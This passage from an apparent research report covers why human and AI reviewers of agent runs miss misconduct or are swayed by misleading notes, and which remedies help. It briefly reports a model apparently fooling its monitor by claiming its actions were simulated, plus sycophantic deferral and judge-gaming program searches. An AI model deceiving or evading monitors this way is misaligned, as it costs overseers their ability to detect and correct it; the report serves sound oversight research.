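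Fleck and Mitroff thought that people missed many tools because they pressed a key too hastily. They let another ten people press a key to take back their previous answer. These people at first missed 27% of the rarest tools but only 10% after corrections, so they had often noticed the tool just after answering. After corrections, they missed 4% of the common tools. The difference between 10% and 4% could be chance, but ten people are too few to rule out a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with less than three seconds per picture in their test, so hasty key presses probably don't explain missed tumours.

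Other evidence suggests that rarity affects where people look. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by adding trials with a known target and telling people afterwards whether they had found it. Eye tracking showed that people inspected about as many items as before and didn't change their criterion, but their attention went more readily to items that resembled the target. This shows that guiding attention better can prevent misses, but not that poor guidance caused them.

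Sensitivity stayed about the same in most of these studies but, as with the reports of absent tones, this doesn't show that people saw normally and only demanded more evidence. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated people judging whether lines were long or short, in an illusion where tails at the ends of a line change how long it looks. The simulated people always used the same standard for "long" and only the perceived length changed, yet the measured criterion shifted while sensitivity stayed the same.

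The causes probably differ between tasks, and more than one may operate at once. A lower threshold for reporting would help a reviewer who sees a suspicious command and considers it too weak as evidence to report, but not one who stopped reading before reaching it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A second reviewer might catch what the first one missed, but only if the second verdict adds new information. Suppose the evidence in one run puts the odds of misconduct at 1 to 2, and a case should stay open while the odds are above 1 to 100. The first reviewer calls the run benign. If reviewers of similar runs pass nearly all the harmless ones and a tenth of the bad ones, this verdict multiplies the odds by about 1/10. The odds fall to about 1 to 20, which is still above the threshold, so the case should stay open.

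A second reviewer then reads the same record, comes to the same conclusion for the same reasons, and multiplies the odds by 1/10 again. They appear to be 1 to 200, so the reviewer closes the case, although nobody has learned anything new. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

The correct factor for the second verdict allows for the first:

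factor = chance of a second "benign" if the run is bad ÷ chance of a second "benign" if it is harmless

where both chances apply only to runs that the first reviewer has already called benign. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the factor is about 1/10 and the odds really are 1 to 200. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 20. If the second reviewer passes every harmless run and repeats 80% of the first one's misses, the factor is 0.8 and the odds are 1 to 25.

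A second reader may therefore add very little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which searching in pairs didn't help people find more rare targets. Two copies of the same AI model could share even more of their errors, especially if both read the same summary.

Reviewers can also count the base rate twice. The monitor that found the deleted log gave a 9% chance of misconduct, which already accounts for how rare misconduct is. If a reviewer adjusts that figure again because only 1 run in 10,000 involves misconduct, they multiply odds of about 1/10 by 1/10,000 and get 1/100,000, which would leave them less suspicious of the run than before the monitor found anything.

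## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to keep a misleading note from swaying an AI judge by warning the judge about it, removing it, getting the judge's verdict before showing it the note, or combining several verdicts. People who review work with an AI's help have mostly the same options. Most of these remedies have reduced errors in at least one experiment. But some also removed useful information, and one of the largest improvements shrank when researchers tested the remedy on new cases.

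### Warnings and other instructions

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies against their false expert note, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Estimated accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Short set of working rules, drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72% |
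| Second check that overturns any "fail" without a specific observed fault | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| Checklist requiring cited evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% | 68% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the judge is right 75% of the time without the note, which is close to Sonnet's accuracy in the main experiment, and that the remedies don't change this. With the warning, for example, accuracy is 75% × 95% + 25% × 12%, or about 74%.

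By this estimate, the warning almost cancels the harm. It also removes more than half of the helpful flips, but the harmful flips matter more because the judge starts with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. The checklist is slightly worse than no remedy.

The checklist may have done so little because a judge can usually find some real flaw to cite. In one run without any remedy, an agent's answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote but didn't paste the link. The judge accepted this when it had no note, but cited the missing link as a reason to fail the work when a note said the work was incomplete. The second check looks only at "fail" verdicts, so it can't catch bad work that the judge has passed.

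Brown and colleagues call their figures optimistic because they wrote the warning and the working rules knowing that the misleading information would be a claim of authority. A developer who doesn't know what will mislead the judge would probably write a less suitable warning. Sonnet also gave up the fewest correct verdicts of any judge in the main experiment, so the results may not apply to judges that defer more.

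Warnings can also work on one task and fail on another. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed AI judges random scores, all below the pass mark, that supposedly came from an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw these scores. On one summary, seeing the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points out of 5. The drop was 0.46 points when the prompt also warned the model to disregard the score, and 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the rating no longer depended on how low the earlier score was, but seeing one still lowered it.

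The warning did better when GPT-4.1 had to decide whether 441 campaign messages complied with a set of rules. Kapetanovic and colleagues report the messages in two groups, depending on whether an older classifier had labelled them correctly. Combining the groups gives these results:

| Instruction | Correct with no earlier label | Correct with a wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
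| Step-by-step analysis | 52% | 42% |
| Warning | 52% | 48% |

The warning reduced the loss from about nine points to four. In the scoring test, it increased token use by 6%, compared with 18% for step-by-step analysis. But the earlier labels were always wrong, so this test couldn't measure how many useful corrections the warning would suppress. Warnings also had a small effect on vision models, raising accuracy on altered images by about four points.

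### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting their analyser's notes to models that audit code. The most promising instruction described each assurance as a claim to verify. When the assurances were false, this instruction raised DeepSeek's detection of flawed functions from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

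The researchers chose this instruction because it did best of four on the first set of functions. The winner of such a comparison is often partly lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new cases. False assurances also did less damage on the new functions, so the instruction had less to repair.

Liu and Gao then developed other remedies on one set of functions and tested the best of them once on another set. In this remedy, the model first checks every claim in the notes against the code. A separate call then audits the function, using the notes that passed and a list of the claims the code contradicts. DeepSeek's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

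Checking in a separate call first roughly doubles the number of calls to the model. It probably works because the first call is only for checking. DeepSeek could disprove most false assurances when asked to, but often didn't check them during an ordinary audit. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note didn't help unless something prompted the model to compare the two.

In an earlier comparison, listing the false claims as contradicted raised detection by 13 points, while deleting them without comment raised it by 6. Removing all assurances didn't improve detection when they were false and lowered it by 10 points when they were true. A list of notes that raises no concern about an operation may itself be reassuring, so deleting a false assurance doesn't necessarily undo its effect.

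### Withholding the user's view

To stop vision models from deferring to users who disputed their moral judgements, Rabby and colleagues hid the objections from the models. When a user objected, the system discarded the conversation and asked the model about the image five more times. One query reworded the question, and the other four cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the image or raised its contrast. The majority verdict replaced the original one if at least three answers were usable and at least 60% of those agreed.

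On real-world images, the share of judgements that InternVL3.5 38B changed after an objection fell from 65.6% to 7.0%. None of the five queries mentioned the objection, so the remaining changes must come from small differences in the image or wording rather than deference to the user.

The researchers reported how often verdicts changed, not how often the final verdict was right, so a consistently wrong model would score perfectly. The five answers also come from the same model, so they may repeat the same mistake. And a user who objects for a good reason, such as knowing what happened just before the photograph, cannot give the model that information.

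Rabby and colleagues also tried keeping the objection and telling the model to reason in fixed steps from what the image shows. On real-world images, the smallest Qwen model then changed its answer 0.7% of the time, down from 27.0%, which was a better result than withholding the objection produced. But on synthetic images, the same instruction raised the rate for a larger Qwen model from 6.7% to 15.0%. Withholding the objection lowered the rate in all six comparisons.

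Hiding the user's view only while the model reasons may not be enough. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, about a fifth of the sycophantic answers to maths problems stayed wrong even after the models were given back the reasoning they had produced without pressure. It is safer to withhold the user's view until the model has given its verdict, or to have a separate copy of the model give the verdict.

### Recording findings before learning the context

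Forensic scientists have a similar method called sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst examines the sample from the crime scene and records which genetic markers it contains before seeing the suspect's profile. If the analyst saw the profile first, a faint signal that might be noise could look more like a real marker because the suspect has that marker. The analyst then compares the sample with the suspect's profile and has to document any change to the first reading. Information the comparison doesn't require, such as a confession, stays hidden.

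In 2013, Kassin, Dror and Kukucka recommended that examiners work in this order. An examiner could still change a conclusion after hearing a misleading story, but there would be a record of the original conclusion. A second examiner could then ask why the conclusion changed when the evidence hadn't.

Some interfaces make people decide before they see an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues studied such measures in 2021 as "cognitive forcing functions", and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that they reduced overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people decide first or wait for information reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Across five other studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

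These measures have drawbacks and don't always work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. An overseer who has to write a full verdict before seeing each piece of advice may also start writing careless verdicts.

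Having AI judges decide first has mixed results. When Liu and Gao had DeepSeek audit a function before it saw the notes, true notes became more useful, raising accuracy by about 5 points. Detection under false assurances also rose by about 5 points, but that increase could be due to chance. They tested this only on their development set.

A stricter version has the judge solve the task first and accept only answers that match its own. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this against a search for programs that would win a judge's approval. On one coding task, the standard judge accepted at least 90 of 96 candidates in each of two runs, while the judge that solved the task first accepted none. But the method protects a judge only on tasks the judge can solve. A smaller judge resisted the search on a task where a leading model failed, because only the smaller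 one could solve it. A developer can check this beforehand by giving the judge the tasks and scoring its answers.

Deciding first can also replace one expectation with another, set by the judge's own verdict. People give less weight to evidence against a choice they have already made, and models tend to rate an action more favourably when it appears in their own previous turn. A judge that has written "pass" may therefore give too little weight to a note that correctly points out a fault. One way to avoid this is to give the first verdict and the note to a fresh copy of the model, so that the verdict does not appear in its own previous turn.

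The copy should also be able to examine the original work. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) had judges extract evidence from two answers in one call, then choose between the answers in a second call using only that evidence. Agreement with human preferences was 4–6 percentage points lower than when judges did both in one call, and their choices depended more on which answer came first. Recording findings early makes later changes visible, but the record leaves things out, and a judge needs access to the source to recover them.

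### Mixing several versions of a model

If the wording of a question sways a model's answer, a developer might ask the question in several ways and combine the answers. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, do something related inside the model. They start with pairs of questions that differ in what they imply, such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and the same question with "challenges" in place of "supports". The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of question gives a direction associated with the bias. They then run several versions of the model, each shifted by a different amount along that direction, and mix their predictions:

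probability of the next token = sum over versions of (weight of the version × probability it gives that token)

The weights depend on how closely the question's activations match the direction. The same shift would not work for every question, because some need a large correction and others need none.

Kim and Torr tested three small open-weight models on three sets of questions, with each question worded neutrally and with two opposite slants. The share of questions that a model got right under all three wordings rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Mistral, on questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 30% to 59%. When four copies of Mistral debated the answer instead, the share fell to 12%, probably because the copies shared the same bias and reinforced it.

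The exception was Llama on a broad set of exam questions. Its accuracy rose by two to four points under each wording, but its answers depended more on the wording, and the share of questions it got right under all three wordings fell from 59% to 50%. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside developers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface.

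*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant context changes, then adds random noise in proportion to that movement. The noise limits how much a small bias can affect which of two close scores is higher. But it can't restore evidence that the judge discounted, and it makes each score less precise.

### Reporting the evidence without the base rate

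A monitor that gives only a verdict or a final probability has already combined the evidence with its own estimate of how common misconduct is. People who use its output can't easily separate the two, and they may count the base rate again. The monitor could instead report the likelihood ratio and let whoever decides what to do supply the base rate.

The deleted log in the earlier example was 1,000 times as likely in a run with misconduct as in one without. With the base rate from Anthropic's July search, about 1 in 23,500, the probability of misconduct given the deleted log is about 4%. With the rate from the wider search, about 1 in 69 million, the odds are only 1 to 69,000. If the threshold for a flag is odds of 1 to 100, the run should be flagged in the first case but not in the second.

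Separate reports let an organisation correct a wrong base rate without rereading the runs. They also show whether two reviewers disagree about the evidence or only about how common misconduct is.

However, a likelihood ratio still depends partly on the setting. Harmless runs might delete logs often in a test about managing files and almost never elsewhere, so the reviewer has to specify which runs the comparison covers. Language models may also be bad at estimating these ratios, and the judges and code auditors in the experiments weren't asked for them. A separate report also doesn't help a reviewer who expected to find nothing, stopped reading early and never found the log.

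### Hiding context or weighing it

The case for hiding context is strongest when the context can't improve the judgment. A random earlier score is unrelated to the quality of an answer, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such information out where possible. Hiding it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the model following a warning. There is also a good case for hiding an account written by the system under review, at least at first. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's claim that everything was simulated.

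But judges often need context. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) notes that complex evaluations typically involve background knowledge, scoring rules and reference answers, which can also introduce bias. Brown and colleagues argue for "calibration, not censorship", meaning a judge should see an earlier verdict but accept it only when its own investigation confirms it. None of their four remedies achieved this.

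The better approach depends heavily on how reliable the context is. The table below uses the flip rates from their test of remedies and three assumptions: the judge is right 75% of the time, as before; the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's; and a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing.

| What the judge does | Accuracy if the note always contradicts it | Accuracy if the reviewer is right 90% of the time |
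|---|---|---|
| Never sees the note | 75% | 75% |
| Sees the note and a warning | 74% | 77% |
| Sees the note without a warning | 69% | 80% |
| Always follows the note | 25% | 90% |

On these assumptions, the warning starts to lower accuracy once the reviewer is right more than about 68% of the time. A real judge would probably respond differently to a reviewer with a known record, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that the warning can go from helping to hurting. Hiding the notes will always appear to help in an experiment where every note is misleading.

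Developers can test both approaches with paired tests, in which a judge assesses the same work twice with only the context changed. The tests need correct and incorrect notes on both good and bad work, so that they measure the benefit of context as well as the harm. If hiding the context works, harmful and helpful changes in verdict should both fall to the level of ordinary variation between runs, which developers can measure by repeating some cases without a note. A judge that weighs context well should still make helpful changes, and should follow a reviewer with a good record more often than one with a poor record.

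The test should also include the remedy without any note, because an instruction can change verdicts by itself. Asking GPT-4.1 for step-by-step analysis lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68% on the messages the older classifier had labelled correctly, even when the model saw no earlier label.

Pairing also makes small improvements easier to detect, because cases with the same result both times drop out of the comparison. In Liu and Gao's final test, separate checking corrected 23 of DeepSeek's verdicts and made 6 correct ones wrong. If the remedy had no effect, each of those 29 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. For Qwen-Plus, the split was 15 to 7, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time.
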